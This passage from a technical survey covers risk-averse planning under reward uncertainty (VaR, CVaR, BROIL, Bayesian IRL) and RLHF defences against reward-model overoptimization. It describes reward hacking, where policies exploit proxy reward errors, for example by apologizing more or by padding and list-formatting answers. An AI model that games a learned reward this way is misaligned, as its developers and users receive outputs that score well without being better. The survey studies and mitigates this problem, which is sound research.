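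maximize y subject to Pr( J(π, r) ≥ y ) ≥ α

where the probability is over the uncertain reward. With α = 0.95, the chosen policy returns at least y unless the true reward is among the 5% least favourable to it. The largest such y for a given policy is its value at risk, VaR_α. At α = 1, as *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out, the criterion is ordinary robust optimization.

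An example with three equally likely rewards shows two weaknesses of this criterion. Policies A and B each do badly under one of the rewards, and the agent can also toss a fair coin to choose between them.

| Policy | Return under r₁ | Under r₂ | Under r₃ | VaR, α = 2/3 | Average of the worst third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

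First, value at risk doesn't depend on how bad the ignored cases are. Policy A would still score 10 if its return under r₃ were −1,000. Second, the mixture scores worse than either policy in it. The criterion is therefore not concave, and a search that improves a policy in small steps can get stuck far from the best one.

For a list of samples, the planner has to choose which ones to ignore and then solve the linear program for a finite list of rewards. But with 2,000 samples and α = 0.95, there are about 10¹⁷¹ ways to choose the 100 to ignore. No known method avoids this kind of search in general, and Delage and Mannor proved that the problem is NP-hard for general reward distributions.

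There is an important exception, which the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also describes. If the rewards have a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, a policy's return is Gaussian too, with mean d·m and variance dᵀΣd. Its value at risk is

d·m − z_α √(dᵀΣd)

where z_α is 1.28 for α = 0.9 and 1.64 for α = 0.95. This is concave when α is at least ½, and standard solvers for second-order cone programs can maximize it.

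The formula also gives the worst-case return over an ellipsoid of rewards around m. In the previous example, with estimated rewards of 1 for left and 0.9 for right, allowing for a Euclidean error of 0.5 guaranteed a return of 6. If each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.30, the same policy returns at least 6 with 95% probability. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's use of probability to justify ellipsoids in linear programs also applies here if the posterior is close to Gaussian.

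The problem is harder still when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* uses policies that don't depend on the past, and in that setting even maximizing the average return is NP-hard. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) approximates the percentile criterion for uncertain transitions with a robust problem that has a rectangular uncertainty set.

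### Averaging the bad cases

The last column of the table shows the conditional value at risk, CVaR_α, which is the average return in the worst fraction 1 − α of cases. With 2,000 equally likely samples and α = 0.95, it is the average of the 100 lowest returns. CVaR_α depends on how bad those cases are, and its value for a mixture of policies is never below the average of the individual policies' values, weighted as in the mixture. In the example, the coin toss has the highest CVaR_α and is the only one of the three policies with no risk of returning 0.

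Sorting the samples would be awkward inside an optimization, because the order changes with the policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula in 2000 that avoids sorting:

CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of ( σ − E[max(σ − X, 0)] / (1 − α) )

Here σ is a threshold, and the formula subtracts a penalty for returns below it. For the top route, with w1 at probability 0.8 and α = 0.9, the return X is 100 with probability 0.8 and 70 with probability 0.2. Setting σ = 70 gives 70. Raising σ to 80 gives 80 − (0.2 × 10)/0.1 = 60, so 70 is the maximum. This is correct because the worst tenth of cases all return 70.

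Brown and colleagues built their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), on this formula. It gives a weight λ between 0 and 1 to the mean return and 1 − λ to the CVaR:

maximize over π: λ E[J(π, r)] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[J(π, r)]

With λ = 1 the planner cares only about the average, and with λ = 0 only about the bad cases. If the samples r_i have probabilities p_i, the whole problem is a linear program over the occupancy frequencies d, the threshold σ and one shortfall z_i per sample:

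maximize λ Σ_i p_i d·r_i + (1 − λ) [ σ − Σ_i p_i z_i / (1 − α) ]

subject to z_i ≥ σ − d·r_i and z_i ≥ 0 for every i, the flow constraints and d ≥ 0

The program needs no rectangularity assumption. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. For the baseline criterion, the planner replaces d·r_i with d·r_i − w_i·μ_E, where w_i are the feature weights of sample i and μ_E are the demonstrator's feature expectations.

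In the two-route example after one demonstration, the top route has a mean of 94 and a CVaR of 70. The bottom route returns 90 either way. The top route scores 94λ + 70(1 − λ) = 70 + 24λ, which exceeds 90 when λ is above 5/6. Randomizing doesn't help, because the score changes linearly with the probability of taking the top route. More demonstrations of the top route change this threshold.

| Demonstrations | Probability of w2 | Mean, top route | CVaR, top route | Agent takes the top route when |
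|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 94 | 70 | λ > 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 98.2 | 82.4 | λ > 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 99.5 | 95.4 | always |

After three demonstrations, w2 is so improbable that even the most cautious setting of λ favours the top route, while a maximin agent with ε = 25 would still take the bottom one. Switching to the top route is reasonable if the evidence really has accumulated at that rate. If w2 stood for a disaster instead of a return of 70, it would be better to set α closer to 1, so that a probability of 0.015 could still make up most of the worst cases.

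CVaR is a worst case over a set of rewards. It is the policy's lowest average return under any reweighting of the samples that multiplies no sample's probability by more than 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.9 the limit is a factor of ten, enough to move all the probability to w2. The weight λ then moves the worst-case reward back towards the posterior mean. At λ = 5/6, after one demonstration, the available rewards are the mixtures with between 1/6 and 1/3 of w2, and the two routes tie when the share of w2 is exactly 1/3. So BROIL solves a robust problem whose set of rewards depends on α, λ and the posterior instead of on ε.

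### BROIL's experiments

Brown and colleagues tried the linear program on two small problems with 2,000 sampled rewards each. In one, a factory's machine ages through four states, and in each the factory can replace the parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheaper on average, but its cost has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. There were no demonstrations, so the samples came from a prior.

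With α = 0.99, CVaR averaged the 20 worst samples. The policy that maximized only the average return never replaced any parts. At λ = 0, the policy replaced the parts with some probability in the second and third states and always in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the worst cases while lowering the average return only slightly.

In the other problem, an agent had to reach an exit on a grid of white and red cells with unknown costs. The single demonstration stayed on white cells, which suggests red is worse, but it never passed through the top right corner, where the shortest path to the exit crosses red. Brown and colleagues set α = 0.95 and compared BROIL with Syed and colleagues' linear program for apprenticeship learning and with maximum-entropy IRL.

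At λ = 0, the version of BROIL that measures return relative to the demonstrator's avoided red cells completely. The demonstrator had never entered one, so entering red was the riskier choice by that measure. It was not the riskier choice for the version that uses absolute return, which took a shortcut through one red cell because white cells might also have low rewards, and a long walk across them would then give a low return.

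The two older methods tried to match the demonstrator's feature totals from starting points where this made little sense. Their policies were highly random and sometimes led away from the exit. Both versions of BROIL had better returns across the posterior. However, Brown and colleagues designed the grid to show BROIL's benefits, and they scored the policies on the same posterior that BROIL had optimized against. The result shows that BROIL works as intended when the posterior is right. Brown and colleagues say that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

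### Larger problems

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended BROIL to continuous states and unknown transition probabilities by improving a neural network policy in small steps. Each round of their algorithm, PG-BROIL, works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Compute the average return v_i of those trajectories under each sampled reward r_i.
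3. Find the best threshold σ by trying each v_i in turn.
4. Adjust the policy to do better under a weighted combination of the rewards, where r_i has the weight p_i [λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α)] if v_i ≤ σ, and p_i λ otherwise.

With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, a reward under which the policy currently does badly counts six times as much as an equally probable one under which it does well. All the reward samples use the same trajectories, so the agent needs no more experience than in ordinary training.

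In one test, a simulated robot could reach its goal faster by crossing a grey area. The area was worth +5 on average but had a 5% chance of being worth −500. Robots trained with a high λ went straight across, while those with a low λ took a longer path around it. At λ = 0 training became unstable and produced a policy with a worse mean and CVaR than the one for λ = 0.2.

Other tests used a posterior learned from a few comparisons between demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot should pick up trash in a white area and stay out of the grey border. In all three comparisons it saw, being in the white area went along with being the better demonstration, so the robot could conclude that sitting in the white area was the goal.

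| Method | Pieces of trash | Steps in the grey border |
|---|---|---|
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 |
| Copying the demonstrator's actions | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Planning on the single best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Generative adversarial imitation | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Planning on the posterior mean | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The last row is the most informative comparison, because its method infers the posterior in the same way and differs only in what it optimizes. Under the average reward, white cells were worth about as much as trash, so the robot had little reason to collect trash. Many individual samples gave white cells a negative value, and picking up trash was the only behaviour that did well under most of them.

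The gap was smaller in a task where a robot arm had to reach a target, sometimes past a region that no demonstration had entered. PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps per episode in that region, compared with 13.5 for the posterior mean. It spent 102 steps at the target, compared with 94.5, with standard deviations above 60. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while none of the five other methods scored above 1.7.

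For TrashBot and Boxing, though, Javed and colleagues reported the value of λ that worked best. They could identify it because they knew the task's true goal, so a planner who is uncertain about the reward can't tune λ that way.

### The case for a plain average

In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli argue for minimizing average regret over the consistent set instead of worst-case regret. They consider a planner that has demonstrations from one environment, must act in a different one, and has no other information. They find worst-case regret too cautious and too hard to compute, and it depends on an arbitrary bound on the rewards. Minimizing average regret only requires planning with the average reward, or centroid.

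In the two-route example, maximin switches to the bottom route as soon as ε is above zero, so even a tiny doubt about the demonstrator changes the decision. Averaging avoids this. If the planner weights all consistent mixtures of w1 and w2 equally, the average reward at ε = 0.01 contains one sixth of w2, and the top route is better by about 5. With the same weighting, the routes tie at ε = 10, and the bottom route is better only above that.

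However, the average depends on the prior, and a uniform prior on the cube of rewards between −1 and 1 has the bias described earlier towards states with more options. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the cube can give different weights to different demonstrator policies not only when demonstrators are flawless, but also under both common models of random mistakes.

Their replacement for the cube limits the values V(s) and penalties A(s, a) instead of the rewards. This removes the bias in the demonstrator's environment and makes the centroid easy to find. The values V(s) are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average to zero. For an optimal demonstrator, the penalty is zero for the demonstrated action and averages to the same positive number for every other action. After rescaling, the centroid is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for the others. In a state that the demonstrator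 never visits, any action could be the best, so with five actions each gets 1/5. If the demonstrator makes random mistakes of the maximum-entropy kind and visits every state, the centroid is log π_E(a | s).

Finding the centroid requires no sampling and little data. If an optimal demonstrator visits 20 states, each with a probability of at least 0.1 per recording, about 60 recordings are enough to get the centroid exactly right with 95% confidence.

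Because the values V(s) cancel, the centroid contains information about which actions the demonstrator took, but not about which places are worth reaching. Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations on a 10 × 10 grid where, in the new environment, each arrow action moved the agent in the opposite direction. The agent tried to repeat the demonstrated actions in the same squares as far as it could. If the demonstrator had been walking towards something on the right, repeating "right" would lead the agent away from it.

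One can defend this by saying that the demonstrations never revealed a destination, and that a planner who knows there is one should use that knowledge to narrow the set. But an average can't protect against disaster, because it gives unvisited lava the same score as any other unvisited square, and the agent has no reason to go around it. Lazzati and Metelli's objections to the worst case are persuasive in tasks where mistakes do little harm. Where some mistakes are irreversible, the planner needs a criterion that treats the bad cases separately, as CVaR does, and has to accept that the result depends on the tail of a prior.

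### Better posteriors

Brown and colleagues named the cost of sampling as the main obstacle to using BROIL on complex tasks, since every new reward meant solving a planning problem. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gets around this by sampling the optimal values Q\* and computing the reward from them:

r(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′)

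Computing rewards from values takes one step and avoids the planning needed to compute values from rewards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea without sampling during training. A neural network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the optimal values, including how the values of different actions vary together. The method, QVIRL, is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. On the Atari game Pong, it scored 19.7, close to the 20.0 of a leading imitation method that provides no posterior.

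The test of cautious planning used 100 random 8 × 8 grids, each with five short demonstrations. ValueWalk, a sampling method from 2024, served as the reference for the true posterior. Returns are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 100 under the true reward.

| Policy | Return under the true reward | Mean over the posterior | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
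| ValueWalk, planning for the mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, planning for CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, planning for the mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, planning for CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

With accurate samples, caution lowered average return over the posterior by about 4 points, raised return in the worst tenth by about 2, and made no real difference under the true reward. With QVIRL's approximation, it lowered the average by 17 points and raised the worst tenth by less than one, which is within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that QVIRL captures the mean of the posterior better than its tail. This is a serious limitation for CVaR, which depends entirely on the tail. AVRIL, an older fast method, was much worse. Its 90% intervals for the reward contained the true value only 52% of the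 time, against 90% for QVIRL.

The last row shows how little information the posterior contained about these grids. The policy that was actually best crossed squares that happened to be harmless, but no demonstration had covered them, so the policy did terribly in the worst tenth of cases.

A planner who distrusts the posterior can also guard against errors in it. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) considers a percentile criterion that must hold for every reward distribution in a given set. If the set contains all distributions with suitable means and variances, and rewards can take any value, the problem is a second-order cone program, as in the Gaussian case. The set can instead contain all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of an estimate. This distance measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another.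 With this set, the program also needs integer variables and is harder to solve.

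## Worst-case planning with reward models learned from human preferences

A language model can produce any text, so nobody can write down its reward as a table or a short list of weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually learn the reward from people's comparisons of the model's responses, then train the model to score well on it. A state is now a prompt x, and an action is a whole response y. Each problem lasts one step, so J(π, r) is the average of r(x, y) over prompts and π's responses to them.

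### How a policy exploits a learned reward

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how good a response is. Developers normally build it from an existing language model. As *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes, they replace the last layer, which scores every possible next word, with one that outputs a single number.

People then look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model from the section on consistent sets, y₁ beats y₀ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Writing y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the other, the log-likelihood of N comparisons is

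ℓ(r) = Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

and training looks for the reward r̂ that makes this highest.

There are two common ways to use r̂. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy alone, draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to maximize

J(π, r̂) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the policy before training. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] over the new policy's responses, and measures how far the policy has moved.

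Either way, strongly optimizing r̂ exploits its errors. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Surveying people at every step would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label the comparisons instead. They trained smaller "proxy" models on these labels, then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy. The gold score first rose, roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appears in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model.

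Some errors in learned reward models are systematic. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy can raise its score on such a model by apologizing more, without improving its answers.

Random errors are also a problem, because the highest score tends to be an overestimate. Suppose 16 responses are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score will be about 1.8 too high, or about 3.2 too high with 1,000 responses.

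### The confidence set

Instead of trusting the best fit, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep every reward that fits nearly as well:

R = { r : ℓ(r) ≥ ℓ(r̂) − ζ }

The tolerance ζ does the job that ε did for demonstrations. It has a more natural scale, though, because statistics connects it to a confidence level: with one unknown number and plenty of data, ζ = 1.92 gives the usual 95% interval. The pessimistic policy then solves

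max over π of min over r in R of [ J(π, r) − J_ref(r) ]

where J_ref(r) is the average reward of some fixed reference responses, such as those in the data.

This is the baseline criterion with the reference policy replacing the demonstrator. Subtracting J_ref(r) is needed because adding any number C(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves ℓ(r) unchanged, and the subtraction cancels that number.

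Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give an example with two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them provides evidence about the reward weight on the second feature but none about the weight on the first, since the first feature is the same in both. The uncertainty about either response's reward can therefore be arbitrarily large, while the uncertainty about the difference between their rewards is small.

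An example shows what pessimism changes. One prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c. The reward of b is fixed at 0, the rewards of a and c lie between −3 and 3, and ζ = 2.

| Response | Record against b | Best-fit reward | Lowest reward in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | won 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| c | won 2 of 2 | 3 | −0.62 |

A policy trained on the best fit always gives c, based on two comparisons that a fair coin would have produced a quarter of the time. A pessimistic policy limited to one response gives a. If it can randomize, it does slightly better by giving c about one time in ten, which raises the guarantee to 0.52. Randomizing helps because a single tolerance covers both responses, so the adversary can't make both as bad as possible at once.

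Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four actions and proved that the best-fit policy loses at least 0.1 on average in it, however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as if training adjusted only the last layer of the reward model. The confidence set is then an ellipsoid around the best-fit weights ŵ, and the worst case has a familiar form:

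(μ_π − v)·ŵ − f √( (μ_π − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_π − v) )

Here v is the reference's feature vector, f is the size of the ellipsoid, and Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the comparisons, where z is the difference between the two responses' features. The small number λ keeps the inverse defined. The penalty is large when the policy differs from the reference in a direction that few comparisons cover. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

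### What the data have to cover

The guarantee has a short proof, which also shows what the data must contain. Write g(π, r) for J(π, r) − J_ref(r), π̂ for the pessimistic policy and r\* for the true reward. Let π_T be any target policy that we would like to match. If r\* is in R, then

g(π̂, r\*) ≥ min over r in R of g(π̂, r) ≥ min over r in R of g(π_T, r) = g(π_T, r′)

where r′ is the reward in R that is worst for the target. The second step holds because π̂ has the best worst case. Rearranging gives

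J(π_T, r\*) − J(π̂, r\*) ≤ g(π_T, r\*) − g(π_T, r′)

The right side is one candidate reward's error in estimating the target's advantage over the reference. It doesn't involve π̂, so the comparisons need to cover a good policy but not every policy that training might reach. If the policy is instead trained on the best-fit reward, the loss also includes that reward's error about the chosen policy, and training selects policies whose value the reward greatly overestimates.

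Zhan and colleagues measure how well the data cover a target policy with a coefficient. For each reward in the class, they divide its error about the target's advantage over the reference by its typical error on the compared pairs, and the coefficient is the largest of these ratios. The pessimistic policy's loss relative to the target is at most proportional to this coefficient and falls like 1/√N, where N is the number of compared pairs. If the target is the reference itself, the coefficient is zero, so the pessimistic policy is at least as good as the reference whenever R, the set of rewards consistent with the data, contains the true reward. This is a good reason to choose the responses in the data as the reference.

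Coverage is much harder to get when people compare long sequences of actions. Suppose a target policy takes each action at most twice as often as it appears in the data. Over 20 steps, a particular sequence can be 2²⁰ (about a million) times as common under the target policy as in the data. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step separately isn't enough in general, even if the total reward is the sum of the rewards at each step.

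Large differences in reward are also hard to estimate, because when one response nearly always wins, the comparisons provide little information about how much better it is. The bound on the loss therefore includes a factor κ, which is 4 when rewards hardly differ and about 150 when they can differ by 5. The number of comparisons the bound requires to guarantee a given loss grows with κ².

### Taking the minimum over an ensemble

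Finding the pessimistic policy exactly is computationally hard in general, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge, and for a neural network even describing R is out of reach. The simplest substitute is an ensemble, a handful of reward models that fit the data about equally well. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, proceed as follows:

1. Train five reward models on the same comparisons. Only the random seed differs, which changes the starting values of the last layer and the order of the data.
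2. Score each response with all five.
3. Combine the scores into one number, either by taking the minimum or by subtracting λ times their variance from their mean.
4. Optimize the policy against the combined number, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

The choice in step 3 matters when one model is badly wrong.

| | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − ½ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
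| Response 1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 3.8 | 1.60 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Response 2 | 1.4, 1.5, 1.3, 1.5, 1.3 | 1.40 | 1.3 | 1.40 |

Averaging picks the first response because of a single inflated score, while the other two rules pick the second.

The minimum is taken separately for each response, so the adversary can use one model for one response and a different model for the next. This makes the uncertainty set rectangular, which adds caution. But the combined score is itself a reward function, so existing training software can use it unchanged.

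Coste and colleagues tested the method with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In one version they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators, who typically agree only 60–75% of the time. With best-of-n sampling and the 44-million-parameter proxy, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Overoptimization did not occur with the minimum or the variance penalty up to n = 12,500, but it did occur with the plain mean when labels were noisy.

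Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The conservative ensembles reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

### Errors that all the models share

An ensemble protects the policy from an inflated score only if some member doesn't inflate it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, checked how often that holds, using human-labelled comparisons instead of a gold model. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, and made five reward models from each. Because the arbitrary number C(x) can give each reward model a different zero point, which would make a minimum over them meaningless, they added a small penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² during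 training to centre every model's scores near zero.

On ordinary test data the 25 models of a given size were nearly interchangeable. At the largest size, their accuracy on a summarization task averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more, and so made a less useful ensemble. Summaries chosen by an ensemble with varied pretraining beat the original policy's 90% of the time, against 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. (These figures use the mean. The minimum did slightly better with small models on this task, but was worse overall.)

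Even in the varied ensembles, every reward model rewarded some of the same flaws in the policy's output. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with 8% in the human data. Policies trained to summarize well doubled the length of their summaries, and those trained to be factual wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

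The true reward lay outside the set of consistent rewards, so taking the minimum over the set couldn't help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for averaged rewards. As an ensemble grows, its members' independent errors cancel, but the policy converges to the one suited to their average reward, including any bias they share.

For the same reason, saving computational resources by using very similar ensemble members may not be worthwhile. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaces three full reward models with one network that has three output layers, and reports similar gold scores with fewer computational resources. The three outputs share almost the whole network, so they presumably share most of its mistakes.

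### Adversarial training that reduces to imitation

Another approach keeps the adversary and drops the ensemble. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, let the adversary choose any reward but charge it for fitting the comparisons badly. With the KL penalty included, the problem is

max over π of min over r of { η [ J(π, r) − J_ref(r) − β KL(π ‖ π₀) ] − ℓ(r) }

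where a smaller η makes a bad fit relatively more expensive. This looks like a contest between two large neural networks, but it simplifies in three steps.

First, under mild conditions the order of the maximum and minimum doesn't matter, so we can solve for the policy first. Second, for a fixed reward the best policy has a known formula,

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy's average reward minus its KL penalty is then the average of β log Z(x). Third, turning the formula around expresses the reward through the policy:

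r(x, y) = β log[ π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Put this into the problem, and Z(x) cancels everywhere: in ℓ(r) because comparisons depend only on differences, and in the first bracket because of the reference. What remains is to choose π to minimize

−Σ log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] ) − ηβ E_ref[ log π(y | x) ]

The first term is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method from 2023 that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The second is the ordinary loss for imitating the reference responses. A developer who adds an imitation term to DPO is therefore planning against an adversarial reward, even if unintentionally.

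Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The original policy gives them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the only data point is that the first was preferred to the second. DPO's loss is lowest when the second response has probability zero, however the rest is divided between the first and the third, so a policy that gives the worst response half the time can still minimize the loss. Adding the imitation term, with the preferred response as the reference, moves all the probability to the first.

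The method would have dropped the third response even if it had been the best of the three, because nobody compared it. As before, the policy is guaranteed to compete only with targets that the comparisons cover well. In tests on two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, the method beat plain DPO on the standard benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, and reduced DPO's tendency to make even the preferred responses less likely.

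### Every reward correlated with the proxy

Confidence sets and ensembles account for limited data, but a proxy reward can also be wrong because its designers measured the wrong thing. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* handles this with a much larger set of rewards, constrained only to have correlation c with the proxy on the behaviour of a reference policy.

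Scale the proxy p and the true reward so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Any reward in the set is then c·p + √(1 − c²)·u, where u has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with p. The adversary controls only u. Let P be the policy's average proxy reward, and let L be the ratio of the policy's frequencies to the reference's. Write χ² for the variance of L under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst case is

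c P − √(1 − c²) √(χ² − P²)

The term P² appears because the adversary can't touch the part of the change in behaviour that lines up with the proxy.

For example, suppose the reference policy picks evenly among four responses with proxy scores −1, −1, 1 and 1, and c = 0.8. A policy that always gives the fourth response has P = 1 and χ² = 3, so its worst case is 0.8 − 0.6 × √2, or about −0.05. A policy that picks evenly between the third and fourth also has P = 1, but its χ² is 1 and its worst case is 0.8. The correlation allows one of the two high-scoring responses to be bad, but not both.

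The paper compares this method with ORPO, an earlier method by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan that optimizes the proxy reward minus a penalty on √χ². Rewards are measured in standard deviations, with the reference policy's reward set to 0.

| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, maximin | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
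| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

On the pandemic task, ORPO, unlike the maximin policy, earned a lower true reward than the reference policy. On the other two tasks, the maximin policy had a better guarantee than ORPO but a lower true reward. An ensemble did worse than both on the language task. The true reward there, before rescaling, started at 15.97 and rose to 16.12 with the ensemble, 16.32 with maximin and 16.51 with ORPO.

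A worst-case reward that scores a traffic policy 19,600 standard deviations below normal doesn't reflect anyone's real goal. Such extreme scores are possible because a correlation constrains the reward very little where the reference policy seldom goes, and not at all where it never goes. Limiting the set of possible rewards to weighted sums of known features makes the worst case more realistic, and in the pandemic task it raised the true reward to 3.7. That version's advantage shrank when the evaluation used features missing from training.

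The planner must also supply c, which depends on the unknown true reward. The paper reports a search over values of c that kept the one with the best worst-case return. It recommends starting at a moderate value, around 0.3 to 0.4, when nothing is known.

### Uncertain labels and shifting prompts

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the worst case to the comparisons themselves, to guard against errors in the recorded preferences. As a simple example, suppose the recorded share of people who prefer y₁ to y₂ is q, but the true share could be anywhere within δ of q. If the policy's implied reward difference is m, the ordinary loss is −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m). This is linear in q with slope −m, so the worst case adds exactly δ|m|. This penalty grows with the policy's confidence, and grows faster when the labels are less reliable. The paper likewise interprets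 its own robust loss as a penalty on overconfidence, and reports better results with noisy labels than plain DPO or earlier robust versions.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the case where users ask different questions from those in the training data. It minimizes the worst loss over all distributions of prompts within a total variation distance of the original. At a distance of 0.1, the adversary can move a tenth of the probability from the prompts the policy handles best to those it handles worst. This helps with neglected prompts, but it doesn't help if the labels for every prompt contain the same mistake.

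*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also applies pessimism to best-of-n sampling, and *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies it to reward model training. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists uncertainty estimates, often from ensembles, as one practical remedy for overoptimization. But *PIRA* (2025) calls such remedies "often complex and difficult to apply in practice". The imitation term is an exception, since it adds only one line to the loss.

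All the experiments in this section trained policies much smaller than today's leading models. The correlated-proxy test on language used a proxy with 70 million parameters and a "true" reward with 8 billion. In most of the experiments another model judged the results, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that a judge trained on the same preference data can miss reward hacking that an independent one detects. There is good evidence that pessimism reduces overoptimization in small models, but any estimate of the benefit for frontier models would be a guess.

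### One uncertain reward or many people's rewards

All these methods assume a single true reward, but some disagreement among annotators reflects real differences in what they want. In practice, the quarter of labels that Coste and colleagues treated as noise could include labels from a minority who consistently want something else.

Suppose 90% of users prefer brief answers and 10% prefer detailed ones, and each user gets 1 from the preferred style and 0 from the other. After 10,000 pooled comparisons, the best-fit reward is higher for brief answers by log 9, or about 2.2. With ζ = 2, the confidence set contains differences from about 2.1 to 2.3. Brief answers have the higher reward throughout this range, so the pessimistic policy always gives brief answers, and the users who prefer detail get 0. More data would narrow the range but not change the policy.

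A planner could instead take the minimum over the two groups' rewards. The best policy would then answer briefly half the time, giving every user an expected reward of 0.5. This is the same formula as worst-case planning under uncertainty, but here it is a fairness rule that gives priority to whoever is worst off. Both rewards are true, so evidence can't eliminate either. A planner who is uncertain about one reward can reasonably ignore a candidate with a probability of 1%, but ignoring 1% of users needs a moral justification. The fairness rule also requires a common scale for comparing the groups' gains, which comparisons between responses don't provide.

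## Checking the policy and asking for more data

Minimizing d_π·r over the rewards in R gives the worst-case return, or floor, of a policy π. This calculation doesn't depend on how the planner found π, so the planner can compute the floor exactly even if π came from an approximate algorithm.

The policy's true expected return is at least this floor if the true reward lies in R and the transition model, from which the planner computes d_π, is right. (Single runs can still fall below the floor, which limits only the average.)

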